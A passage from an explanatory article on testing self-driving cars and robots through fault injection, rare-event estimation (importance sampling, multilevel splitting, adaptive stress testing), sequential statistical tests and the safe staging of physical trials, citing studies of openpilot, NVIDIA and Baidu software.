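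Rubaiyat and colleagues also measured how long an injected fault took to change the car's commands, trigger an alert and cause a hazard. The average time between the alert and the hazard ranged from 2.71 to 6.08 seconds across the scenarios. Because a typical reaction time is 1.8 seconds, they concluded that drivers would generally have enough time to respond. But these averages don't show how short the shortest warnings were, and the operator in the Uber crash had needed three seconds to respond to a routine alert. Openpilot also gave no alert in 402 of the 1,316 hazards.

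In some runs, a camera fault made the car leave its lane, and the car then hit the vehicle ahead while trying to return. The fault may still have been active during the collision, so it could have caused the collision directly rather than by making the car leave its lane. To test for escalation, an experimenter could run matched pairs, end the fault in both runs as the car crosses the line, and put the car back in its lane in only one. If collisions are more common in the runs where the car isn't put back, leaving the lane contributed to them.

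### Calculating which faults are dangerous

Injecting faults at random can take a long time to uncover a hazard. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. They first ran each scenario 50 times without faults, and no hazards occurred. They then injected about 5,000 random faults over several weeks and still found no hazards.

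They therefore developed a way to calculate which faults to try. It uses a safety margin:

safety margin = distance the car can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop

In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second when another car cuts in, and the margin shrinks from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6. The margin becomes negative, so the car can no longer brake in time.

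The calculation works as follows:

1. Train a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the values in the driving software affect one another from one moment to the next. The training data include runs with and without random faults.
2. Take one moment from a fault-free run and replace one value with a faulty one.
3. Use the network to predict the car's motion a moment later, and calculate its new stopping distance.
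4. Keep the fault if the margin was positive without it and is zero or negative with it.
5. Inject the chosen faults in the full simulator.

Each scenario had 98,400 possible faults, since any of 41 types of fault could occur at any of 2,400 moments. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days per scenario. The calculation took less than four hours and picked out 561 faults across three scenarios. Simulating those took another 54 hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard, usually a collision with a pedestrian.

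The 82% measures how well the method chooses faults, not how dangerous a typical fault is. The 460 faults are about one in 640 of all possible faults. Jha and colleagues did not simulate every fault the calculation rejected, so they may have missed some dangerous ones.

### Why cars absorb most faults

A car can recover from a brief fault because its software soon processes new sensor data and recalculates its commands. The wrong value may also conflict with readings from other sensors, and filters smooth out sudden changes. In 2,400 tests of the NVIDIA software, Jha and colleagues flipped bits in the results of calculations on graphics processors. Of these faults, 1.9% changed the car's commands, and none caused a hazard. Another 7.35% made the software crash or freeze. Jha and colleagues expect backup systems to handle such cases but did not test this.

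A fault that changes the car's motion may still be harmless if the car has time to correct it. In one run, a fault corrupted the throttle for 30 consecutive frames. The car sped up, then braked more than in the fault-free run until it had made up for the extra speed. In another run, also with 30 faulty frames, the car did not have enough time to stop. The two runs used different software, so they are not directly comparable, but they illustrate how the danger of a fault can depend on when it occurs.

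The 460 dangerous faults each affected a single frame, and all occurred at 68 of the 7,200 moments tested. These were typically moments when the software first registered a pedestrian or the car began to brake. Deleting the pedestrian at such a moment can do more damage than a long fault on an empty road. To separate timing from duration, an experimenter could inject faults of 1, 10 and 30 frames at each of several starting times, keeping everything else the same.

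In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of a fault's timing with that of its location. They flipped two bits in the weights of openpilot's driving network, and the weights stayed corrupted. The table shows how often the simulated car then followed another vehicle too closely.

| | Random time | Time chosen for danger |
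|---|---|---|
| **Two random bits** | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **Two bits chosen for their effect on driving** | 31.0% | 42.3% |

Timing made a difference only when the corrupted weights mattered for driving. Even then, collisions with the vehicle ahead rose from 21.5% to 24.5%, which could be chance if there were 400 runs in each group. The test may also have underestimated the effect of timing, because the random times all fell within a 20-second period when the car was travelling fast and approaching another vehicle.

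Injecting faults at the chosen times cut the average time between injection and hazard from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds. Faults that steered the car to the right caused a hazard in 1.3 seconds on average. Even an immediate alert would usually come too late for a driver who needs 1.8 seconds to react.

### Six kinds of false perception

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) injected errors between perception and control, so their tests don't depend on a particular camera or detector. They define a hallucination as any false perception that the control module treats as real. The simulated car had to cross a one-way street at an intersection without traffic lights, while five vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. The control module predicted when a gap in the traffic would appear and adjusted the car's speed to reach it.

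They ran 18,356 simulations, 8,695 without injected errors and 9,661 with the injection module switched on. Normal sensor noise was present in both groups. There were six types of error:

- Missed detection removed a real vehicle.
- A blind region hid everything within an angle of 40° to 60°.
- Angular drift rotated the perceived positions by 5° to 25°.
- Phantom perception added a vehicle that did not exist.
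- Latency delayed the information by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds.
- Linear drift changed the perceived distance of every crossing vehicle from the intersection by up to 100%.

About 1% of the runs without injected errors ended in a collision. The odds ratios below compare the odds of a collision with the odds in those runs, so a ratio of 5.20 means that about 5% of runs ended in a collision.

| Error | Odds ratio for a collision | 95% interval | Reduction in average minimum distance |
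|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | 5.20 | 3.91 to 6.88 | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69 to 6.54 | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | 2.52 | 1.94 to 3.27 | 1.72 m |
| Phantom perception | 2.23 | 1.53 to 3.17 | 1.60 m |
| Latency | 1.81 | 1.11 to 2.81 | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift | 1.46 | 0.68 to 2.74 | 1.52 m |

Across all six types, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high as without injected errors, and the average minimum distance to another vehicle fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres.

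The ranking depends on which versions of each error the researchers chose. A drift of 25° to the right raised the odds of a collision to 7.23 times the baseline, while none of the four leftward drifts had a detectable effect. The shorter delay also had no detectable effect, but the longer one tripled the odds. Errors that removed the third crossing vehicle or added a false version of it reduced the odds of a collision to 0.24 times the baseline. These patterns probably reflect the layout of this one intersection.

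Nascimento and colleagues also varied how persistent the errors were. In the intermittent setting, a random draw in each cycle of about 15 milliseconds determined whether the module injected the error. In the permanent setting, a single draw at the start determined this for the whole run. For a given probability, errors were present for the same share of the time on average in both settings, but the permanent setting concentrated them in fewer runs. The odds of a collision were 2.34 times the baseline in the intermittent setting and 3.86 times in the permanent one. This suggests that the car could often correct its course between brief errors.

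The permanent runs also show a problem with the distance results. The researchers used probabilities of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, so only about 18% of the permanent runs should have contained an error. Even if the minimum distance had been zero in all of those runs, the average would have fallen by only 1.57 metres, but the reported drop was 1.73 metres. Something besides the injected errors must have differed between the groups, perhaps the injection module's computing time. A control with the module on and the probability set to zero would measure this difference.

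The collision results are more convincing because the odds of a collision rose with the probability of an error. The odds were no higher than the baseline when that probability was 1% or 5%, but 8.53 times as high when it was 50%. The odds ratio of 3.86 understates the danger of a permanent error because most of the runs it covers had no error. If those error-free runs had the normal 1% collision rate, about one in six of the runs with an error ended in a collision.

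### Testing two faults together

Two faults can be harmless separately but dangerous together. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second would normally stop 10 metres short of an obstacle. A perception delay of 0.4 seconds uses up 6 metres of that margin. Weak brakes, which slow the car by 5 metres per second every second instead of 7, use up another 6.4 metres. The car still stops in time with either fault alone, but with both it hits the obstacle at almost 5 metres per second.

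To test for such an interaction, an experimenter needs four groups of runs. These invented results show the number of collisions in 1,000 runs of each kind:

| | Normal brakes | Weak brakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal perception** | 10 | 40 |
| **Delayed perception** | 30 | 150 |

The delay adds 20 collisions per 1,000 runs when the brakes are normal and 110 when they are weak. The interaction is the difference, 90 collisions. If the runs are independent, its 95% interval is about 62 to 118.

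The experimenter should decide in advance how to measure the interaction. If the faults simply multiplied the odds of a collision, we would expect 113 collisions with both faults present, so the interaction would look much smaller on the odds scale. The number of additional collisions is more useful for estimating harm.

An interaction also doesn't show that one fault causes the other, because the experimenter introduced both. To test for that, the experimenter would inject only the first fault and count how often the second error appears. That frequency is separate from how dangerous the two errors are together. A perception error might rarely lead to a braking error but be very dangerous when it does.

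The openpilot studies don't fully test whether faults interact. Rubaiyat and colleagues corrupted the camera's distance estimate in some tests and both the camera and radar distances in others. Hazards followed 0% of the active faults with the camera alone and 27.3% with both. The researchers attribute those hazards to the radar, but they didn't test the same distance errors in the radar alone, so the camera fault may have contributed.

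Zhao and colleagues tested faults that caused acceleration, steering or both. With the acceleration fault, 43.8% of runs ended in an accident, compared with 97.5% with the left-steering fault and 98.8% with the combined fault. Because steering alone caused so many accidents, an interaction between the two effects would be hard to detect. The researchers also searched for a separate pair of bits to cause both effects, rather than injecting the first two faults together. A better test would inject weaker versions of the two faults, separately and together.

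### Driving models that work from images

Engineers usually inject faults into the images or instructions when a model turns camera images directly into a driving path, because it doesn't produce a list of vehicles they could alter. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving vision-language-action (VLA) model that predicts the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes an explanation. They took camera images from 1,996 recorded driving scenes and added noise or fog, or made the images darker or brighter.

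The heaviest noise changed the model's explanation in 52.7% of scenes but raised the average error in its path only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. Across all eight image changes, the path moved 5.3 times as far when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest using this link to monitor the model for unsafe plans. But they identified changes by comparing each explanation with the one for the clean image, and a car driving through fog wouldn't have a clean image. The altered explanation also may not have caused the altered path, because the same noise could have changed both.

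This was an open-loop test, in which the model predicts a path but doesn't drive. The next image is the same whatever the model predicts, so errors can't compound through the car's movement, and there are no collisions to count. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the predicted path and the next image shows the result. *ICR-Drive* (2026) uses closed-loop simulation to test altered instructions because the effects of a misunderstanding can compound as the car drives.

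*ReasonBreak* (2026) uses both kinds of test. Its closed-loop test randomly corrupts the model's input at every inference step to see whether simple disturbances can accumulate into a dangerous outcome. But because the disturbances never stop, a growing deviation from the intended path wouldn't prove that an early error was growing. To test that, an experimenter could corrupt a single image in one of two matched runs and check whether the runs keep diverging.

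### Making injected faults realistic

Injecting faults can identify weaknesses in self-driving software, but the hazard rates from these tests don't measure how often those weaknesses will lead to harm. Engineers sometimes object that injected faults are too artificial to predict what will happen on the road. For example, Jha and colleagues set many values to their maximum or minimum, and Zhao and colleagues chose their bits from about 53 billion possible pairs.

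Engineers can inject errors that real perception software has made. To collect these errors, they can run the software on recorded drives, compare its output with carefully checked labels, and list every missed pedestrian, false vehicle and wrong distance. The sequence of classification changes in the Uber crash could also be injected. Nascimento and colleagues cite earlier work that used production data to train statistical models of perception errors. These models can generate new error sequences with similar timing.

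The timing of injected errors matters because real errors often come in runs. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing ten particular frames in a row would be one in ten billion. But if each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is about 4%. A test that scattered the same number of misses at random would give the car far more opportunities to recover.

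Recorded errors may not include rare faults, and they may stop being realistic once the car brakes earlier or later than it did in the recording. The engineer can address this with a model that generates each error from the current distance, lighting and previous errors. The model also needs to be able to add false objects. Some existing models only alter or remove real ones.

The engineer can also use recordings to weigh how dangerous an error is against how often it happens. Suppose one perception error occurs every 1,000 kilometres and leads to a collision 1% of the time, while another occurs every million kilometres and leads to a collision 80% of the time. Over a million kilometres, the first would cause about ten collisions and the second fewer than one. A campaign that ranked errors only by how often they caused a collision after injection would rank the second error above the first.

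## Estimating rare harm from a limited number of runs

To rank errors by the collisions they would cause, an engineer has to estimate how often each one ends in harm, which is difficult when harm is rare. A robot that injures someone in one run out of 10,000 has a 97% chance of completing 300 test runs without injuring anyone, so 300 runs without an injury do little to distinguish it from a robot that never injures anyone.

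### What a clean series of tests can prove

Suppose a robot completes n independent runs without an injury. If the chance of an injury is p in each run, the chance of such a series is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For more than about 30 runs, a simple approximation called the rule of three is accurate enough:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs

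After 300 runs without an injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is about 1% per run. That is too high for a robot that will do 20 jobs a day in someone's home, because a 1% rate would mean an injury every five days on average. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million runs without an injury.

As with matched runs, repeats in the same kitchen may not be independent. If the 300 runs took place in ten kitchens and the layout alone determined whether the robot hurt someone, the upper bound would be 26%.

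*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. According to GlobalSpec, the report assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving 24 hours a day, year-round, at an average of 25 mph. That fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time needed |
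|---|---|---|
| Show that the death rate is no higher than the benchmark, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Show that the death rate is 20% lower than the benchmark | About 5 billion | About 225 years |
| Estimate the death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

The first figure comes from the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the calculation uses a binomial model, which treats each mile as an independent trial with the same chance of a death. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the 5 billion figure relies on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. But a fleet that met the 20% target would have about 44 deaths in 5 billion miles, so the objection matters more when there are only a few crashes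 to analyse.

Fleets have grown since then. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo's 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco in 2024 are enough to study common injuries. At human rates, we would expect about ten reported injuries over that distance (77 per 100 million miles), but only 0.15 deaths. A developer may also change the software several times while the miles build up, which makes the older miles weaker evidence about the newest version.

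Engineers can learn more from a limited number of runs by concentrating on dangerous situations. A search that produces a collision shows that one can happen, but not how often. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for AI agents in general and argues that safe deployment depends on how often a catastrophic event might occur. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting estimate that rate, while adaptive stress testing looks for ways the event could happen.

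### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the engineer makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian only when someone steps out from behind a parked van. Someone does so in one run out of 1,000, and the robot hits them 2% of the time. The true collision rate is therefore 2 in 100,000, and an ordinary series of 1,000 simulated runs would almost certainly contain no collision. The engineer can do better as follows:

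1. Find out how often each condition occurs in normal use. Here, someone steps out in 0.1% of runs.
2. Choose a higher frequency for the test, such as 50%.
3. Give each run a weight W, its probability in normal use divided by its probability in the test. A run in which someone steps out gets 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and any other run gets 0.999/0.5, or about 2.
4. Carry out N runs and record I = 1 for each run with a collision and I = 0 for the rest.
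5. Calculate the estimate:

estimated rate = (W₁I₁ + W₂I₂ + … + W_N I_N) ÷ N

In 1,000 runs, someone steps out in about 500, and the robot hits the person in about ten. The estimate is 10 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or 2 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 31% of that rate. Ordinary testing would need about half a million runs to be as precise.

If the test changes the odds of several events in a run, the engineer multiplies their weights to get the weight of the run. Over many steps, these products can vary so widely that a few runs may dominate the estimate. For example, if each of 100 steps contributes a factor of either 0.9 or 1.1, the weight of a run can range from 0.00003 to almost 14,000. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) notes that earlier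 methods did not scale to long sequences of decisions, and presents a method that learns to change the odds according to the current state of the system.

### A test in deliberately dangerous traffic

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues kept the weights manageable by changing the traffic at only a few moments. They started from a simulation in which the other vehicles drove as people do in recorded traffic, then trained a neural network to choose when one nearby vehicle should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. All the other vehicles continued to drive normally.

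Most moments on the road carry no risk of a crash, so the network learns nothing from them. The researchers removed these moments from the training data and joined the rest together. In a preliminary test, this removed 99.3% of time steps. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

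| Setting | Normal traffic | Dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 |

On the two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the dangerous traffic, but the method reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of only about 2,100, because crashes with unequal weights carry less information than the same number of ordinary crashes. Based on the published rates, reaching this precision would take about 30 crashes in normal traffic and about 290 in the dangerous traffic.

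Feng and colleagues checked their method against 234 million simulated tests in normal traffic, and its weighted crash rates agreed with the results of those tests. At the rate they report, the tests contained about 37 crashes, which is enough to roughly confirm the overall rate but not the rate of each type or severity of crash.

On the tracks, a real Lincoln car drove among vehicles that existed only in a simulator, so a crash damaged nothing. The car's sensors could not detect the simulated vehicles, so these tests leave out the errors that sensors make with real traffic. Nobody could run 25 million track tests to check the result. The study also varied only moving objects and road layout, two of the six kinds of condition in a standard model of driving scenarios, and all the moving objects were vehicles. It would not cover a pedestrian crossing at night, as in the Uber crash, or a mislabelled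 map, as in the Cruise crash.

The experiment did not test whether errors compound, but an engineer could use its weights to estimate how often a particular chain of events occurs. The engineer would add up the weights of the crashes in which, say, the software lost track of a vehicle and then braked late, and divide the sum by the total number of tests.

### Importance sampling on walking robots and robot arms

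Feng's group has since extended the approach to other robots. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score how likely a situation was to end in failure, and used the scores to choose both training data and test scenarios.

One test used a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, walking over bumps and hollows. Across about 120,000 weighted runs for each version, the additional training and a switch between two policies cut the estimated failure rate from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000 runs. Failures included falls and hard knocks to the robot's body, but also getting stuck and running out of time, so the failure rate isn't a rate of harm.

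The other test used a physical arm that had to put a banana on a plate. In 50 weighted trials, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% (95% interval 6.22% to 16.72%) to 3.72% (1.31% to 6.63%). He and colleagues call these estimates imprecise and report an effective sample size of only 12.44:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

The effective sample size would be 50 if all 50 weights were equal, and close to 1 if one weight were far larger than all the others. The interval for the original policy is still narrower than 50 ordinary trials would give at the same failure rate, at about 10 percentage points wide instead of 17.

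A weakness of the design is that the same network selects the test scenarios and determines which of the two policies controls the robot. If it underestimates some kind of failure, it may pick the wrong policy for situations where that failure can occur and leave them out of most tests. The published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. For a simulated robot that might hit a person, it could work like this:

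1. Carry out 1,000 runs and record how close the robot came to the person in each.
2. Keep the 100 closest runs. The largest gap among them is the first level, and the chance of coming that close is about 0.1.
3. Make small random changes to these runs, such as a slightly different walking speed, and keep only versions that stay within the level. A statistical rule for accepting changes keeps common conditions common and rare ones rare. Continue until there are 1,000 runs again.
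4. Find the closest 100 of the new runs, which set the next level, and repeat until the robot touches the person.
5. Multiply the probabilities.

If there are six levels with a probability of 0.1 each, the chance of contact is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Estimating this takes about 6,000 runs. If the runs at each level were independent, ordinary testing would need about 18 million runs to match the precision. In practice, the runs at each level are partly copies of one another, so the estimate is less precise. Repeating the whole procedure several times shows how much the estimate varies.

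*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) uses a version of this method to test self-driving software. This version sets the levels during the test, as in the steps above, because an engineer can't easily tell in advance which levels will be close enough together.

The levels can also be the steps in a chain of errors. Suppose a robot carrying tea grips the mug by the rim in 1 run out of 50. The mug then tips in 1 case out of 10, the robot moves it over someone's hand in 1 out of 20, and tea lands on the hand in 1 out of 5. The chance that all four happen in a run is 1 in 50,000.

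The engineer has to measure each probability in runs where the earlier errors in the chain have already happened. Suppose the robot moves the mug over someone's hand in 1 in 20 of those runs, but in only 1 in 100 runs overall. Using the overall rate would give an estimate of 1 in 250,000, which is five times too low. The higher rate after earlier errors could mean that those errors make the later one more likely, but crowded tables could also cause all of them.

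Splitting works badly if the measure of closeness doesn't capture the danger. A child hidden behind a van may be about to run out, but if the robot passes well clear of the van, the run will look safe and the procedure may discard it.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a search for the most likely way in which a system could fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes it as a repeated exchange between a search program and a simulator:

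1. The search program chooses what the environment does next, such as how a pedestrian moves or how much noise a sensor has.
2. The simulator carries this out and lets the software under test respond.
3. The simulator reports how likely the chosen event was and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The search program receives a score and uses it to make better choices.

The score rewards likely events and penalizes runs that end without a failure, based on how far the system was from failing. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes this penalty and adds severity to the score, which would also suit a search for chains of errors that end in serious harm.

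Suppose a car will hit a pedestrian who suddenly sprints, and the sprint has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The car will also hit a pedestrian who hesitates just as sensor noise rises and the car in front brakes. If these three events are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 5, their combined probability is 1 in 125. The search would rank the second path higher because it is more likely, although none of its events looks alarming by itself. The method is therefore useful for finding chains of small errors.

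*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. They also searched for differences between ACAS X and the older system it was meant to replace. An engineer could use the same idea to look for situations in which a robot causes harm only when an error has been introduced.

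An engineer can estimate the failure rate with importance sampling, using the most likely path to a collision to choose which conditions to make more common. The probability of that path isn't enough to give the rate, since thousands of less likely paths may add up to a greater risk. As with RedVLA's search for dangerous object positions, the share of attempts that end in a collision isn't a failure rate either.

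### How a precise estimate can be wrong

These estimates all depend on a model of what happens in normal use, which *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) calls the "operational likelihood model". In the delivery robot example, the engineer assumed that someone steps out from behind a van in 1 run out of 1,000. If the true figure is 1 in 200, the true collision rate is five times the estimate, and more simulated runs will make the estimate look more certain without correcting it. Feng and colleagues had large sets of recorded traffic to work from, but the developer of a household robot may have no comparable record of how often toddlers grab at a moving arm. The estimate also depends on the simulated robot behaving like the physical one.

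Missed types of failure are harder to notice. Suppose the delivery robot also hits people when low sun blinds its camera, in 3 runs out of 100,000, and never when someone has stepped out from behind a van. The true collision rate is then 5 in 100,000. The engineer doesn't know about the sun and runs the same 1,000 tests. In about 98.5% of such test series, no sun-related collision occurs, and the estimate is around 2 in 100,000, less than half the true rate. In the other 1.5%, there is usually one such collision, with a weight of about 2, which raises the estimate to about 200 in 100,000, 40 times the true rate. Although almost every individual estimate is wrong, the method is unbiased because the estimates average out to the true rate.

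One version of Feng and colleagues' method underestimated the crash rate, even though crashes became more frequent as they trained the dangerous traffic, which looked like progress. They avoided this problem by collecting the training data with a fixed strategy instead of the one the network was learning. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) also notes that estimates become less stable when failures occur in several separate sets of conditions.

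*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a partial remedy called a defensive mixture. The engineer draws a fixed share of the runs from normal conditions, which limits the weights. If the share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. But the delivery robot's estimate was badly wrong with a weight of only 2, so the engineer should also report the largest weights and check how much the estimate changes without those runs.

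A separate series of ordinary runs also helps, because it doesn't favour failures the engineer already knows about. If 10,000 such runs contain no collision, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the total collision rate, including collisions from unknown types of failure. This bound is still six times the true rate in this example.

### Stopping a comparison early

Physical trials are slow, so researchers like to stop once the answer seems clear. This is risky with an ordinary statistical test, which assumes they chose the number of trials beforehand. If there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. Checking twice, halfway through and at the end, raises this to about 8%, and checking after every trial raises it further.

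Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed one called STEP for comparing the success rates of two robot policies. It can also compare one policy under two sets of conditions, such as with and without an introduced error. The procedure is:

1. Choose the highest acceptable chance of a false positive and the maximum number of trials.
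2. Divide that chance among the trials. With 5% and a maximum of 50 trials per policy, each trial adds 0.1 percentage points to the budget.
3. Before the experiment, calculate which results would justify stopping after each trial without exceeding the budget so far, whatever success rate the two policies share.
4. After each pair of trials, compare the totals with these limits, and either stop or continue.
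5. If the maximum is reached without a clear result, report that the test was inconclusive.

Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to recorded trials of physical robots. In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of trials and the other in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed, instead of the 50 actually run. In a cleaning task, where a policy succeeded in 80% of trials in familiar conditions and 28% in unfamiliar ones, it would have stopped after 8 to 13. But in two comparisons where success rates differed by 8 and 9 percentage points, the test was still inconclusive after 100 trials of each.

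Rare outcomes still take many trials. In a simulated block-stacking task, one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time. With false positives limited to 1%, STEP needed 225 trials of each policy to tell them apart. It would need as many to distinguish a robot that never injures anyone from one that does so in 3% of runs. Its calculations also treat the two series of trials as independent, so matched runs need a sequential version of the paired analysis.

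Early stopping can distort the estimated size of an effect even when the false-positive rate is correct, because a test is more likely to stop when chance has made the effect look larger. The distortion is severe if a team stops at the first injury and estimates the injury rate as one divided by the number of runs. If the true rate is 1%, this estimate averages 4.7%, because series that happen to end early produce very high rates. The team should still stop after an injury, but it should plan for this beforehand and use an estimate that accounts for the stopping rule.

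## Making physical tests safe

The aim is to hurt nobody, even though the experimenter deliberately makes a robot or car do dangerous things. Stopping at the first injury only limits how many people a test can hurt. Even ordinary testing is one of the riskier times to be near a robot. OSHA's technical manual cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during assembly, installation, testing, programming or maintenance, when workers may be within the robot's reach.

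### Hazards of the test itself

A hazard analysis of the test should cover everything the experiment adds, including the device that introduces the error, the people who reset the scene and the protections, which can cause accidents too. In one of OSHA's examples, a worker entered the space of a running robot, and the arm pinned the worker against a post called a "safety pole". In another, a worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then signalled that the robot could resume, and the robot struck the worker. Something similar could happen in a test if a staff member puts a dropped cup back on the table and the policy continues its task.

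The device that introduces the error may be a few lines of code that alter a message between modules, or a motor that shoves the gripper. The *STPA Handbook* lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and all four apply to such a device. Suppose it should shift a robot's estimate of a cup's position by 3 cm for one second:

| What goes wrong | Possible result | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| The shift doesn't happen | Staff go in to check the device while it is still armed | A rule that nobody enters until the device is off |
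| The shift happens when it shouldn't | The arm moves toward someone who is resetting the scene | A switch on the gate that disables the robot and the device |
| The shift comes too late | The gripper is already carrying a full mug | A check that allows the shift only during the planned stage |
| The shift doesn't end | The next user works with a robot that misjudges positions | A separate timer that ends the shift |

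The shift can also be the wrong size. If someone confuses centimetres with metres, the arm may swing to the edge of its reach. A fixed limit on the shift, stored outside the script that runs the experiment, would prevent this.

The device must also be unable to change the protections. If the code that introduces errors runs on the same computer as the speed limiter, one bug could cause a dangerous movement and remove the limit on its speed. OSHA suggests using checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, to check whether a robot's safety settings have changed. An experimenter could compare the checksums from before and after every session.

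### From simulation to supervised operation

The safest order is to start with no hardware and add one source of danger at a time. Each stage needs a criterion for moving on:

| Stage | What is real | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Only the software | The team has a protection against the worst outcome it has found for each error |
| 2. Real controller, simulated world | The robot's computers and their delays | The error device and the emergency stop pass a set number of trials without a failure |
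| 3. Robot with reduced energy | A slow robot with a light load and nobody in reach | Paths and stopping distances match the simulation within a set margin |
| 4. Dummies or soft targets | Contact, building up to normal speed and load | The team knows which errors exceed the force limits, and has excluded them from later stages with people |
| 5. Closed site | The whole task, with staff outside the danger area | No protection has failed and no outcome has been worse than predicted |
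| 6. Supervised operation | Normal work, with people nearby | The team has met the injury-rate target it set for unsupervised use |

The rule of three helps set the number of trials. If the emergency stop works in all 60 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 5%. These trials are easy to run at the second stage because they need no moving robot, but the team should repeat some of them with the real brakes.

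After fitting a new gripper, increasing the load or updating the software, a team should restart testing at the earliest stage that the change could affect. A team can also combine stages, as Feng and colleagues did when they drove a real car among simulated vehicles.

The last stage is safer in some workplaces than in others. A study group at IEEE (2025), an engineering association, judged that most risks from humanoid robots in warehouses are manageable if companies apply existing standards. It found the most severe combination of risks in outdoor delivery, where a robot must handle unstable ground, weather and unpredictable people.

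At the sixth stage, the team should mostly record errors that the robot makes by itself. Some errors should never be introduced near people, however well the earlier stages went:

- Errors that weaken a protection, such as blinding the sensor that detects people or disabling the brakes.
- Failure to detect a person, if the person is real.
- Loss of balance in a humanoid.
- Release of a heavy, hot or sharp load.
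- An unexpected start while someone is resetting the scene.
- Any error that can cause harm before the protections respond, such as the fastest-acting steering faults in Zhao and colleagues' simulations.

Many of these errors are safer to test with substitutes, such as lukewarm water instead of boiling water or a blunt copy instead of a kitchen knife. The copy should have the same weight and shape as the knife, because a lighter copy would slip from the gripper differently.

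### Limits on speed, force and space

When a worker programs a robot from within its reach, OSHA advises a maximum speed of 250 mm per second. Low speed gives people time to move away and greatly reduces the energy of an impact. For example, a 2 kg pan has about 1 joule of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second but only 0.06 joules at 250 mm per second. However, if the robot drops the pan from one metre, the pan lands with about 20 joules at either speed. The test therefore also needs limits on the weight of the load and how high the robot lifts it.

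A force limit has to trigger below the highest force the test allows, because the arm keeps pushing briefly after the limit triggers. If the force rises by 1,000 newtons per second and the robot takes 0.05 seconds to react, the peak will be about 50 newtons above the trigger level. The experimenter should measure this overshoot with a force sensor and subtract it from the highest allowed force to set the trigger level.

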